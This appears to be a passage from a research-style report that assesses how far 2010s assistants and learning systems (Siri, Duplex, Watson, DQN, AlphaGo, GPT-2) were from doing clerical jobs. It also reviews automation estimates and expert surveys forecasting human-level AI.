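The firm tested smart speakers separately. RAIN News' *Google Assistant tops smart speaker IQ test from Loup Ventures* gives scores of 88% for Google's, 75% for Apple's, 73% for Amazon's and 63% for Microsoft's. All four understood almost every question.

By 2018, assistants seldom misheard people. By Loup's standard, Siri misunderstood 11 questions but got about 168 wrong, so at least 157 of its failures came after it had understood the question. Often the assistant lacked the necessary function or information. Alexa's iPhone app, for example, could not set reminders or alarms or send emails and texts, although other versions of Alexa could do some of this. When a tester asked where to buy golf clubs, Alexa recommended a set of women's clubs and did not name a shop.

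The questions behind the 93% score were nothing like a clerk's work. Each was short, self-contained and unrelated to the one before, so an assistant could answer them all correctly without remembering anything from earlier ones. None required it to work for an hour or notice that two documents disagreed. Loup also chose questions that reflected how people already used assistants, and revised them as the products improved. People soon stop asking for things that never work, so a test based on ordinary use leaves out most of what an assistant cannot do.

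Loup Ventures recognized that a useful assistant would need more awareness of context. When asked what was on the calendar, such an assistant might reply that the next meeting was in 20 minutes at a particular café, then compare the drive with the bus and offer directions, as a competent secretary would without being asked.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The computer scientist Hector Levesque wanted a replacement for the Turing test that did not reward deception, so he proposed a test about pronouns. The organizers' report on the 2016 contest, *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, gives a pair of sentences in which John removes a water bottle from a backpack. The first ends "so that it would be lighter" and the second "so that it would be handy".

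In the first sentence "it" is the backpack, and in the second it is the bottle. The sentences differ by one word, so grammar does not help a reader tell which is meant. The reader has to know that removing a bottle makes a backpack lighter, and that things are easier to reach outside a bag. According to IEEE Spectrum, changing one word also makes it less useful to search for words that often appear together, a common shortcut at the time.

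Such sentences are common in clerical work. A clerk who reads "The supplier refunded the customer because they had been overcharged" has to know which account to correct, and software that guesses will sometimes credit the wrong one.

The contest had two rounds. The first used 60 pronoun problems, mostly taken from published writing, and the second would have used sentences from pairs like the one above. To win the $25,000 prize, a system had to score at least 90% in both rounds and come within five percentage points of human performance. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz had tested a larger collection of problems on 21 people, whose answers matched the intended ones 91% of the time (*Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, 2016). The researchers then picked the problems on which people agreed most reliably.

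Four teams entered six systems. The best official score was 48%, hardly better than guessing. Unexpected punctuation in the input had caused errors in one team's systems, and two of them scored 58% after the organizers corrected it. No system qualified for the second round, so the organizers did not hold it.

The entrants were two independent researchers and two university teams, so the contest may understate what a large company could have achieved in 2016. It is still good evidence that the builders of assistants had no ready-made common sense to add to their products. According to the contest's website, Commonsense Reasoning, the contest was offered again in 2018 and the sponsor later withdrew the prize. Neural language models have since made such problems easy but, as with Alexa's skills, success in one program did not carry over to another. Davis wrote a few years after the contest that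 systems trained to resolve pronouns could do so almost perfectly, while translation programs could still make mistakes on the same kinds of sentence.

### Facebook M

In 2015 Facebook unveiled M, an assistant in its Messenger app that was meant to accept almost any request. CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018) describes M as intended to book appointments, order flowers and deal with customer service. According to Social Media Today, Facebook also wanted it to negotiate lower utility bills.

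M could do much of this because people helped to run it. Contractors oversaw every request from its users, who numbered only about 2,000 and were all in California. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge* reports that M's human staff drew pictures on request and that M once had parrots sent to a rival news organization. The staff worked around the clock for more than two years. Even so, Fortune (2015) reported that M could not call an Uber when a journalist asked.

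Facebook hoped to learn from these exchanges and rely less on people, since it could not hire enough staff to serve Messenger's 700 million users. In April 2017 it released an automated version of M to the public, which monitored conversations and suggested features such as polls, stickers and location sharing. When a CNNMoney reporter and a friend were discussing a novel that involved bloodless corpses, M suggested that they make dinner plans. Facebook closed the service in January 2018.

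The two versions of M are the nearest thing to a controlled comparison from the period. They shared a name and an app, but the version with people could handle a wide range of errands, and the version without them offered stickers. Facebook never published the share of requests that the software completed alone, so outsiders cannot measure how much it contributed to the first version. But if the software could have done most of the work, the company would have had a strong reason to release it.

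### Google Duplex

Google chose a much smaller target with Duplex, which it demonstrated in 2018. Duplex telephoned restaurants and booked tables in a realistic voice, with pauses and "ums". This is a real clerical task, and Duplex could sometimes do it well. The New York Times' *Google’s Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019) describes a call in which a restaurant manager repeatedly asked Duplex for the date and party size, then asked whether there would be any children. Duplex replied that it was booking for a client and was not sure. The manager thought it was like talking to a real person.

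Google told the newspaper that people began about 25% of Duplex calls and stepped in at some point in about 15% of the calls that the software began. The software therefore completed about 64% of calls alone (0.75 × 0.85). Engadget's *Many Google Duplex calls are from real people instead of AI* (2019) added that Duplex might need training on more real calls before it could handle every situation.

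In the newspaper's trial, human callers made three of the four successful bookings. Four bookings are too few to contradict Google's figures, but they show how much a customer's experience could vary. At one restaurant, Google used a human caller again the day after a successful booking there.

Google sometimes used a person because it was unsure whether a restaurant took bookings or suspected that the user was a spammer, so the 36% of calls that involved a person is not a failure rate. Google said it was being cautious out of respect for businesses. The 64% that the software finished alone could also include calls that ended without a table, so it doesn't measure success. Duplex was a substantial achievement for a single task with a predictable script, but it also suggests how far the technology was from doing a receptionist's job, where callers choose the subject.

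### Watson after *Jeopardy!*

IBM hoped to turn Watson's 2011 quiz victory into a business that advised professionals. But in 2012 Adams and colleagues wrote that Watson lacked the common sense of a typical five-year-old, and compared the reprogramming it would need for each new field to brain surgery on a person who changes jobs.

In Watson's best-known medical project, MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began working with IBM in 2012 on a system that would read patients' records and medical research and suggest treatments, starting with leukaemia. A University of Texas audit later found that the hospital had spent about $62 million on the project by August 2016, and doctors were still not using the system to treat patients. The hospital had meanwhile changed its electronic records software, and nobody had adapted Watson to work with the new records. Adapting it would have taken another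 engineering project, for a change that a doctor could have handled with some training.

The auditors examined contracts and spending and gave no opinion on the quality of Watson's advice, so their findings are better evidence about the cost of adapting such a system than about its medical ability. Poor management may also explain part of the cost. In 2022 IBM sold much of its Watson health business to an investment firm.

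### The distance from a clerk's job

The assistants of the 2010s scored approximately zero on Nilsson's employment test, which counts the jobs that machines can do acceptably. None could have taken over any of his 22 example jobs. Duplex, the strongest case, did one of a receptionist's many tasks and needed frequent help from people. Siri and Alexa could save an office worker a few minutes a day, but the worker still had to divide each errand into requests the assistant could handle, supply the missing information and check the result.

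That division of labour explains how products that answered 80% or 90% of Loup's questions were so far from being able to hold a job. Offices pay clerks partly to work out what an unclear request involves, and the design of these assistants left nearly all of that to users and programmers. Developers have since replaced much of that design with language models that interpret a whole request and choose which software to use, although Apple's *App schema domains* still specifies a fixed format for developers to describe common actions, such as drafting an email.

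## How close were the learning systems of the 2010s?

While companies were developing assistants such as Siri and Alexa, other researchers built systems that learned by playing a game millions of times or by processing huge amounts of text from the web. These systems did even less office work than the assistants, but today's AI descends from them.

### Learning Atari games from the screen

In 2015 DeepMind published the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) had described a first version. According to *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), the program received only the picture on the screen, the score and a list of possible actions. It had no information about the rules or which part of the picture was the player.

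DQN used deep reinforcement learning, which means training a neural network by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. DQN learned each game by repeating four steps:

1. The network took in the last few screen images and estimated, for each possible action, how many points would eventually follow.
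2. The program usually chose the action with the highest estimate. Sometimes it chose at random, so that it would discover moves it had not tried.
3. It stored a record of the screen, the action and the change in score.
4. It drew random batches of stored records and adjusted the weights to make its estimates more accurate.

Kumaran and Hassabis report that performance fell severely when they switched off this relearning from old records, which they call experience replay.

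Nobody told the program the correct estimates. It calculated a target for each one from what happened next:

target = r + γ × (highest estimate for the next screen)

Here r is the number of points just earned, and γ is a discount factor, which DeepMind set at 0.99. An action therefore got credit for leading to a promising screen, even if it earned nothing right away. The program chose about 15 actions a second, so a point ten seconds away counted for 22% of a point now (0.99^150), and a point a minute away for about 0.01%. This is one reason DQN did badly at games that required long plans.

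DeepMind tested DQN on 49 games and scored it on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a professional games tester. DQN beat earlier learning programs at 43 of the games and scored above 75 at 29. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) describes those 29 as games at human level or above, which is slightly generous given the cut-off of 75. The scores varied widely between games. DQN scored more than 1,300 in Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. It learned to dig a tunnel at one end so that the ball bounced around behind the wall. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, because the player has to cross a dangerous room and fetch a key before earning any points, and random moves almost never get that far.

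DQN's method was general, since DeepMind used the same algorithm, network design and settings for all 49 games. But DeepMind trained a new network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for one game could not play another well. DQN therefore partly met Adams and colleagues' requirement that new tasks must not require reprogramming. Nobody had to rewrite the program for a new game, but each new network had to learn from scratch.

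Its skill could also be superficial within a single game. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) describes tests that researchers at the company Vicarious ran on A3C, a more efficient successor to DQN. After A3C had learned Breakout, it failed when they moved the paddle slightly higher or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, concluded that such systems had learned only which moves worked in the situations they had practised, not what a wall or a paddle was.

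### 926 hours against two

Lake and colleagues compared how much practice DQN and people needed. DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game. At the Atari's 60 frames a second, that is about 926 hours (they give 924), or more than 38 days of continuous play. The professional tester had practised each game for about two hours, so DQN had about 463 times as much practice.

Researchers looked closely at the video game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes while avoiding bears and birds, then has to get inside before time runs out.

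| Player | Practice at Frostbite | Score as a share of the professional's |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | None | 1.5% |
| DQN | 926 hours | Less than 10% |
| Improved DQN | 2 hours | Less than 3.5% |
| Improved DQN | 116 hours | 19% |
| Improved DQN | 231 hours | 46% |
| Improved DQN | 926 hours | 83% |
| Professional tester | About 2 hours | 100% |
| Tomer Ullman, a co-author | About 15 minutes | 180% |
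| Joshua Tenenbaum, a co-author | At most 20 minutes | 155% |

The co-authors' results are informal. Each comes from a single session after two minutes of watching expert play on YouTube, while the professional's score is an average over 30 sessions. Still, after about five minutes of practice, both co-authors had scored more than 80% of the professional's average. The gap between minutes and hundreds of hours is too large for these details to explain.

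One reviewer called the comparison unfair because people, unlike DQN, begin with years of experience. A 20-year-old has been awake for roughly 117,000 hours, about 126 times as long as DQN played Frostbite. A person new to the game already knows that things fall into water, that bears are dangerous and that video games usually have levels to complete.

Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. People learn new tasks quickly because they never start from nothing, so a machine needs comparable knowledge to learn like a person. They also listed goals that a person could adopt at once, such as getting the lowest score or beating a friend by only a little, but DQN would have needed retraining for each. An office worker's goals change in a similar way when a manager says that speed now matters more than detail.

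Researchers had begun trying to give game-playing networks this kind of head start. One system learned 13 Atari games by imitating expert networks, then learned new games faster. It took one or two million frames, or about five to nine hours of play, to reach scores that might have taken a network starting from scratch four or five million frames. Lake and colleagues found that people could reach those scores in a few minutes.

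Later systems needed less practice, even without much prior knowledge. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero, which learned to predict the results of its actions, scored above the human level at the median across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. It still did poorly at Frostbite, and it used a great deal of computation to get more from each hour of play.

### Go, chess and Dota 2

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, and searched through possible continuations. Lake and colleagues report that it learned first from 160,000 games between human experts and then from 100 million or more games against itself. They estimate that Lee had played about 50,000 games in his life. Neural networks and search were useful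 for other games, but AlphaGo's knowledge of Go was not. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) points out that nobody could explain a different board game to AlphaGo and expect it to play.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing itself, given only the rules and no human games. It played 44 million games of chess in nine hours on thousands of specialized chips. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, it beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 155 games, losing six and drawing the rest. DeepMind used almost the same learning algorithm for each game but trained a separate network for each, so nothing AlphaZero learned from Go helped it at chess. It also needed the exact rules to look ahead. Its successor, MuZero, learned to predict the results of moves without knowing the rules and could also learn Atari games, but again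 with a separate network for each.

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five spend most of an hour fighting for control of a map. Each player sees only part of the map, and early decisions can have effects much later. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told the US Congress in 2018 that the system practised for the equivalent of 180 years a day (Brockman, in *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*), or about 1.6 million hours. A top professional has played at least 12,000 hours, so the system got up to about 130 professional careers' worth of practice every day. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, in two straight games.

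OpenAI used the learning algorithm and code behind its Dota network to train a robot hand to turn a block, which is strong evidence that the method was general. It also kept training the same Dota network as the publisher changed the game's rules, and the network still played well after these modest changes. But the network was trained on only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, received the state of the game as numbers instead of screen images, and could do nothing outside Dota.

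Brockman argued that working on harder problems had led researchers to build more general systems, by letting the machine learn more for itself instead of supplying the knowledge by hand. The progress from AlphaGo to AlphaZero supports this. Yet in each of these projects, people chose the task and provided both a simulator in which the system could fail millions of times without consequences and a score that measured success. Offices have no such simulator or score, so a method that needs thousands of years of practice can't learn payroll on the job.

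### Universe and World of Bits

In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a software platform that let a learning program use a computer much as a person does, by looking at the pixels on a screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. It included about a thousand environments, mostly browser games. OpenAI hoped to train a single system that could use its experience of these to master unfamiliar ones quickly, and suggested that such systems might one day manage a user's email or calendar. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that the most important product of Universe would be general-purpose algorithms that could apply experience from many domains to a new problem.

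The first results were mostly in games. One program played the table-tennis game Pong at four times normal speed and, after an hour of training, scored +17 on a scale from −21 to +21. People scored −11, but this version of the game tested quick reactions more than intelligence.

Universe also contained 80 small browser tasks called Mini World of Bits. In the easiest, a program had to click a particular button, and the hardest included replying to a contact in a simulated email app. In *World of Bits* (2017), Shi, Karpathy and colleagues added tasks based on real websites. They paid people online to write questions answerable from a website and to demonstrate how to find the answers. They saved the web traffic so that the sites would stay the same for every test. Programs trained on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning could complete a range of the tasks, but did much worse than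 people.

Trial and error works badly on web pages because a program gets no reward until it has finished the task. If a page has 100 things to click and a task needs three correct clicks in order, random clicking will succeed about once in a million attempts. *Learning to Navigate the Web* (2019) reduced this problem by starting the program on a form that was already partly complete. In a flight-booking task, for example, the program might at first have to fill in only the destination. The program reached a 100% success rate on several difficult tasks without human demonstrations, although its designers had to arrange the progression from easier to harder forms.

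People complete about 94% of the tasks in MiniWoB++, an extended version of the set. No learning program matched their average until 2022. *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* (2022) attributes the success mainly to using more human demonstrations, up to 400 times as many as in earlier studies. The demonstrations totaled about 6,300 hours, or roughly 60 hours for each of 104 tasks, most of which a person can do in seconds. The program also relied on the code behind each page, and its performance fell by 75% when it had only the picture on the screen.

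Success on these miniature pages did not reliably predict success on full websites. In a 2023 test on realistic sites, the best program based on GPT-4 completed 14% of tasks, while people completed 78%.

OpenAI dropped Universe within about two years. In January 2025 it released Operator, which looked at screenshots and used a virtual mouse and keyboard, much as Universe's designers had imagined. But Operator was built on a language model that had already learned a great deal about websites, forms and instructions before it practised using a computer. *Multimodal Web Navigation with Instruction-Finetuned Foundation Models* had similarly found that starting from a language model already trained to follow instructions improved success on MiniWoB++ by 25%.

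### GPT-2: one network for many tasks

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion weights, and OpenAI trained it on the text of about eight million web pages only to predict the next word. Users could then get it to attempt other tasks by writing text that made the answer a likely continuation. If they put "TL;DR:" after an article, GPT-2 tended to write a summary, because people on the web often put that abbreviation ("too long; didn't read") before one. To get a translation, they gave it a few pairs of English and French sentences, then an English sentence without its French translation.

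This was a different kind of generality from AlphaZero's. The same weights attempted every task, so nobody had to train a new network for each. The quality varied a great deal:

| Task | GPT-2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Work out what a pronoun refers to in Winograd sentences | 71% | 64% for the best earlier system; over 90% for people |
| Supply the last word of a passage | 63% | 59% for the best earlier system; over 95% for people |
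| Answer questions about a passage | 55 out of 100 | 89 for people |
| Translate French into English | 11.5 out of 100 | 33.5 for the best system that learned without paired translations |
| Answer factual questions from memory | 4% | 30–50% for systems that could look up documents |
| Summarize a news article | Hardly better than three random sentences from the article | – |

The first two results are impressive for a system with no training for those tests. The best corrected score in the 2016 Winograd contest was 58%, on a different set of sentences. The translation score is also less weak than it looks, since OpenAI had removed most foreign-language pages from the training text. The summaries are better evidence of how the system would do office work. They read like summaries but often got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash, and an employer would not accept such errors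 from a clerk handling invoices.

OpenAI reported that GPT-2's longer texts sometimes repeated themselves, changed subject abruptly or described impossible events such as fires under water. Even on popular subjects, only about half of its attempts were reasonable. GPT-2 could take in only about 1,000 word-pieces at a time, and it retained nothing from one session to the next. On the Levels of AGI grid that Google DeepMind later proposed, it would be in the general column, near or below the bottom of the "emerging" level.

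### The dispute over deep learning

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, underlies all of these systems. In January 2018, a year before GPT-2, Marcus wrote that deep learning might be "approaching a wall" and that researchers would need to supplement it with other techniques to reach AGI. He listed ten weaknesses, including that it needs huge amounts of data, transfers poorly to new tasks, struggles with open-ended reasoning and is easily fooled.

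Marcus thought most of these arose because modern networks could fill gaps between their training examples but could not go reliably beyond them. He illustrated this with an experiment from 1997, in which he trained small networks to repeat a number they were given, using only even numbers written in binary (ones and zeros). The networks learned to repeat even numbers, including some they had not seen, but failed on every odd number, although a person would have grasped the rule. Given 15, for example, they answered 14. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the networks had never needed to produce a 1 in the last place. To overcome this limit, Marcus proposed combining deep learning with symbolic AI, in which programs follow explicit rules that apply to any value.

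Other researchers objected within days. Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main US association for AI research, who replied that deep learning also learns how to represent information and had translated text better than any symbolic AI system had. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, agreed and suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, in which people label the correct answer for each example.

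Not all of Marcus's critics believed that larger networks would be enough. OpenAI came closer to that view. Brockman told Congress that the computing power behind the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold in about six years and was doubling every 3.5 months, and he expected large increases for at least five more years. But he said OpenAI did not know whether this would be enough for AGI, and thought it unwise to be very confident either way. Lake and colleagues sympathized with the hope that AI needed only enough data and computing power, but doubted that it was realistic.

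The two sides disagreed most usefully about where general knowledge would come from. If a network cannot go beyond its training examples, one answer is to build in rules, and the other is to train it on examples so varied that few tasks are entirely new to it.

### What later results showed

The wall Marcus warned of did not appear. He had considered training networks to predict the next frame of a video, without human labels, and wrote that he saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference". GPT-2 and its successors learned by the same principle, predicting words instead of frames, and became good at open-ended inference. In 2018 Marcus believed that nobody had even tried to use deep learning on questions such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, which language models now answer easily.

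He had also observed that deep learning lacked a way to learn a concept from a spoken or written definition. His example was "schmister", a sister over 10 but under 21, which a person can use correctly after hearing it defined once. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, definitions of made-up words. It generally used the words properly in a sentence, without any change to its weights.

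Marcus proposed four challenges that he thought would push AI beyond what it could learn from large labelled datasets:

- **Understanding any video or text well enough to answer open-ended questions about it.** Current models can do this for many videos and texts, though they still make mistakes.
- **Answering school science questions that require reasoning.** In 2016 the best entry in a contest on 13- and 14-year-olds' science questions got 59%. By 2019 a system based largely on language models got more than 90% on a similar exam, leaving out questions with diagrams.
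- **Learning one game in a way that helps with others.** In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that SIMA, a system trained on several 3D games, did nearly as well on average at a game it had not practised as a version trained only on that game. Both were still well short of people.
- **Building a tent or a set of shelves from instructions.** This looks the most distant, since robots still struggle in unfamiliar kitchens.

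Other parts of the critique have held up well. Language models need far more data than people do. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion word-pieces, more than 100,000 times as much. Networks also remain easy to fool in odd ways. KataGo, a Go program based on AlphaZero's methods, usually plays much better than any human but was unreliable in positions unlike those it had practised. In 2022 researchers trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by surrounding its stones in an unusual pattern, and a human amateur learned to do the same.

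It is harder to judge whether AI needed the symbolic methods that Marcus recommended, because there is evidence on both sides. AlphaGo already combined networks with a conventional search program, and many language models now write and run computer code, which manipulates symbols as he wanted. But the models learned to write that code through deep learning, and nobody had to build logical rules into the networks.

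OpenAI was right that more computing power would bring much more general systems, but wrong about some of the details. Epoch AI later estimated that the computing power for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year, less than half the elevenfold growth that a 3.5-month doubling implies. General knowledge came mainly from text, rather than from experience of many games as Universe's designers had hoped. Reinforcement learning became most useful for office tasks after a network had already learned from text.

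These results changed some forecasts more than others. Irpan (2024), an AI researcher, updated the forecasts he had published in 2020 for AGI, which he defined as a system that matches people at 95% of economically valuable work. He moved his date for a 10% chance of AGI from 2035 to 2028 but kept his date for a 50% chance at 2045.

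## How much paid work could 2010s technology do, and when did experts expect the rest?

During the 2010s, several groups of economists and computer scientists tried to estimate something close to Nilsson's fraction, the share of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. Their estimates ranged from under 5% to nearly half, mostly because some counted whole occupations while others counted individual workers or single activities. All of them relied on judgments about what engineers could build with the techniques of the day, rather than on observations of machines doing jobs. Other researchers asked AI experts when machines would be able to do the rest.

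### The 47% estimate

The most famous figure comes from Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*. They put 47% of US employment in occupations at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". They got there in four steps:

1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the descriptions of 70 occupations in the O*NET database. They marked an occupation 1 if current equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They chose only occupations they felt sure about.
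2. They picked nine O*NET variables that measure what machines found hard. Three concern handling objects (such as finger dexterity), two concern creativity (originality and fine arts), and four concern social skill (such as negotiation).
3. They trained a statistical program to predict the marks from the nine variables.
4. They used the program to give all 702 occupations in their data a probability of automation, and added up the jobs in occupations that scored above 70%.

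Clerical jobs scored near the top. Data entry scored 99%, bookkeeping clerks 98%, payroll and file clerks 97%, general office clerks and most secretaries 96%, and executive secretaries 86%. At least seven of Nilsson's example jobs scored above 70% (receptionist, library assistant, paralegal, proofreader, security guard, dishwasher and roofer's helper), but the assistants then on sale could do none of them. Frey and Osborne estimated what was technically possible over an unspecified number of years. They declined to predict how many jobs employers would automate, which also depends on wages, regulation and public resistance.

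The weak point is the 70 marks. When Frey and Osborne trained the program on half of them and tested it on the rest, it scored about 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The marks therefore followed a consistent pattern, but they could still be consistently wrong. The program's output also contradicted their marks for at least one large occupation. They had marked waiters as not automatable, but the program gave waiters a 94% probability of being automatable, so every waiter in the United States counts towards the 47%. Frey and Osborne wanted the program to correct mistaken marks, but these 70 were supposed to be the occupations they were surest of.

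### From occupations to workers

People with the same job title do different tasks, so Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, used Frey and Osborne's probabilities to estimate the risk for individual workers. Their data came from an international survey of adult skills in which people report what they do at work. Among US workers, they estimated how the probabilities varied with tasks such as selling, influencing others and working with one's hands, and with education, pay and other characteristics. They then calculated a new probability for each person. Only 9% of US workers had a probability of automation above 70%, compared with Frey and Osborne's 47%. The average across 21 countries was also 9%, ranging from 6% in South Korea to 12% in Austria.

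Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation. Arntz and colleagues, who use the occupation as their clerical example, found that only 24% of these clerks worked with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. This is good evidence that bookkeepers talk to people, but weaker evidence that bookkeeping requires it, because a machine might settle the same query by email.

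The cut-off also explains much of the fall from 47% to 9%. Calculating probabilities for individuals moved many jobs from the extremes towards the middle, and a job that drops from 90% to 65% leaves the high-risk group without becoming safe. According to BCBC's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018), a summary by a Canadian business council, a later OECD study gave 14% of jobs in 32 countries a probability above 70% and another 32% a probability between 50% and 70%. A cut-off of 50% would have brought the total to 46%, almost Frey and Osborne's figure. Arntz and colleagues started from the same probabilities, so their 9% corrects one assumption of the earlier study but still depends on the 70 marks.

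### Activities, tasks and test questions

The McKinsey Global Institute, a consultancy's research arm, divided about 800 occupations into some 2,000 activities for a 2017 report. Its analysts judged which of 18 human capabilities each activity needed and whether existing technology could supply them. They concluded that machines could take over about half of the time people spend on paid work, but could fully automate fewer than 5% of occupations. Full automation is rarer because machines must be able to do every activity in a job. If a job had five unrelated activities, and machines had a 50% chance of being able to do each one, the chance that they could do all five would be about 3% (0.5⁵). Clerical work consists largely of processing and collecting data. In the United States, McKinsey rated about 69% of the time spent processing data and 64% of the time spent collecting it as automatable,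 compared with 9% of the time spent managing people.

In 2018 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell asked the narrower question of which tasks suit machine learning. They wrote a list of 23 questions, such as whether a task has clear inputs and outputs and whether plenty of digital examples exist. Paid online workers used it to rate the activities in O*NET on a scale from 1 to 5. Nearly every occupation had some suitable tasks, but hardly any had only suitable tasks. Brokerage clerks and credit authorizers were among the highest-scoring occupations and massage therapists scored lowest, but the averages ran only from about 2.8 to 3.9, so most jobs scored close together. The list was also based on machine learning as it was then. Tasks scored lower if they required long chains of reasoning or common sense, and language models have since made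 both less of an obstacle.

Stuart Elliott's 2017 study for the OECD came closest to testing machines, though it still relied on opinion. Eleven computer scientists judged which questions computers could answer in the adult skills survey that Arntz and colleagues used. The questions cover reading, arithmetic and solving problems on a computer, and some are small clerical tasks. One published example gives the test-taker an inbox of requests for meeting rooms and a booking system that contains a clash. Elliott concluded that only about 13% of workers used these skills every day at a level clearly above that of computers. This finding concerns three skills rather than whole jobs, so it is less alarming than it looks beside the 9% estimate. A worker who reads no better than a computer may still have knowledge that nobody else in the office has, such as which supplier to ring.

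Frey and Osborne rated clerical jobs as unusually exposed to automation, and McKinsey estimated that the share of data work, the bulk of a clerk's day, that machines could do was well above the average for all work. But McKinsey's results imply that machines would take over parts of most jobs long before they took over whole ones. Nilsson's measure counts only whole jobs, so McKinsey's figure of under 5% is the most defensible of these estimates by that measure, though even it was an estimate of what technology could do once adapted.

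### What experts were predicting

Predictions about the rest of human work depend heavily on the question experts are asked. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 for which Müller and Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). They avoided "artificial general intelligence" because it would associate the survey with one group of researchers. Their definition required a machine to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that he or she could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later wished they had explained "most", since "most professions" differs from "the professions most people work in".

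The survey went to 549 people, and 170 replied. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Walsh (2017) objected in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that only 29 of the respondents came from the list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI and so probably already took the idea seriously. The objection is fair, but the two groups' median dates for a 50% chance were only ten years apart, at 2040 for the AGI group and 2050 for the most-cited researchers.

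In Müller and Bostrom's survey, only 4% answered "never" when asked by what year there would be a 50% chance of machines that could do most jobs. They also report a 2006 poll at a Dartmouth College conference, where 41% of those voting said that machines would never simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. The respondents were different people, but the wording probably also contributed to the gap, since it is easier to believe that a machine will do most jobs than that it will reproduce everything about a mind.

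For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed a less self-selected group in 2016, everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. They got 352 replies, a response rate of 21%. They kept the name HLMI but defined it much more strictly, and repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. The 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues.

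| Survey | What machines must be able to do | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | "most human professions", as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | "every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | 2061 |
| Same question, 2022 | Same | 2060 |
| Same question, 2023 | Same | 2047 |

The stricter definition went with a date about 20 years later, as expected. But an easier definition did not always bring an earlier date. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey whose definition required machines to beat the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, instead of at every task. That should be a good deal easier, yet respondents gave a 50% chance by 2060, almost the same date as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

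### Every task and every occupation

The strangest result in these surveys comes from two questions with nearly the same meaning. Grace and colleagues asked most respondents about HLMI, which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others about "full automation of labor", which arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts, which ran the surveys, told respondents to leave out cases such as jury service and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

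| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (full automation of labor) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If an occupation is made up of tasks, a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the two dates should be roughly the same. Different people answered each question, so no one contradicted themselves. But the gap appeared in all three surveys, so chance cannot explain it.

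Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for the 69-year gap and offer several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. That difference seems too small to explain the gap, unless respondents expect a catastrophe that would set science back by decades. People who got the occupation question had also just estimated when four jobs would be automated (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named a job they thought would be among the last automated. Having just thought about a surgeon's work, they may have found "all occupations" more daunting than other respondents found the abstract words "every task". Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

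The last suggestion is that respondents read the occupation question as asking whether employers would actually use the machines, although the wording rules this out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, makes this mistake when it describes full automation of labor as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". Language models wrote most of the review's first draft and researchers checked it, so both seem to have overlooked that wording, and busy respondents could easily have done the same.

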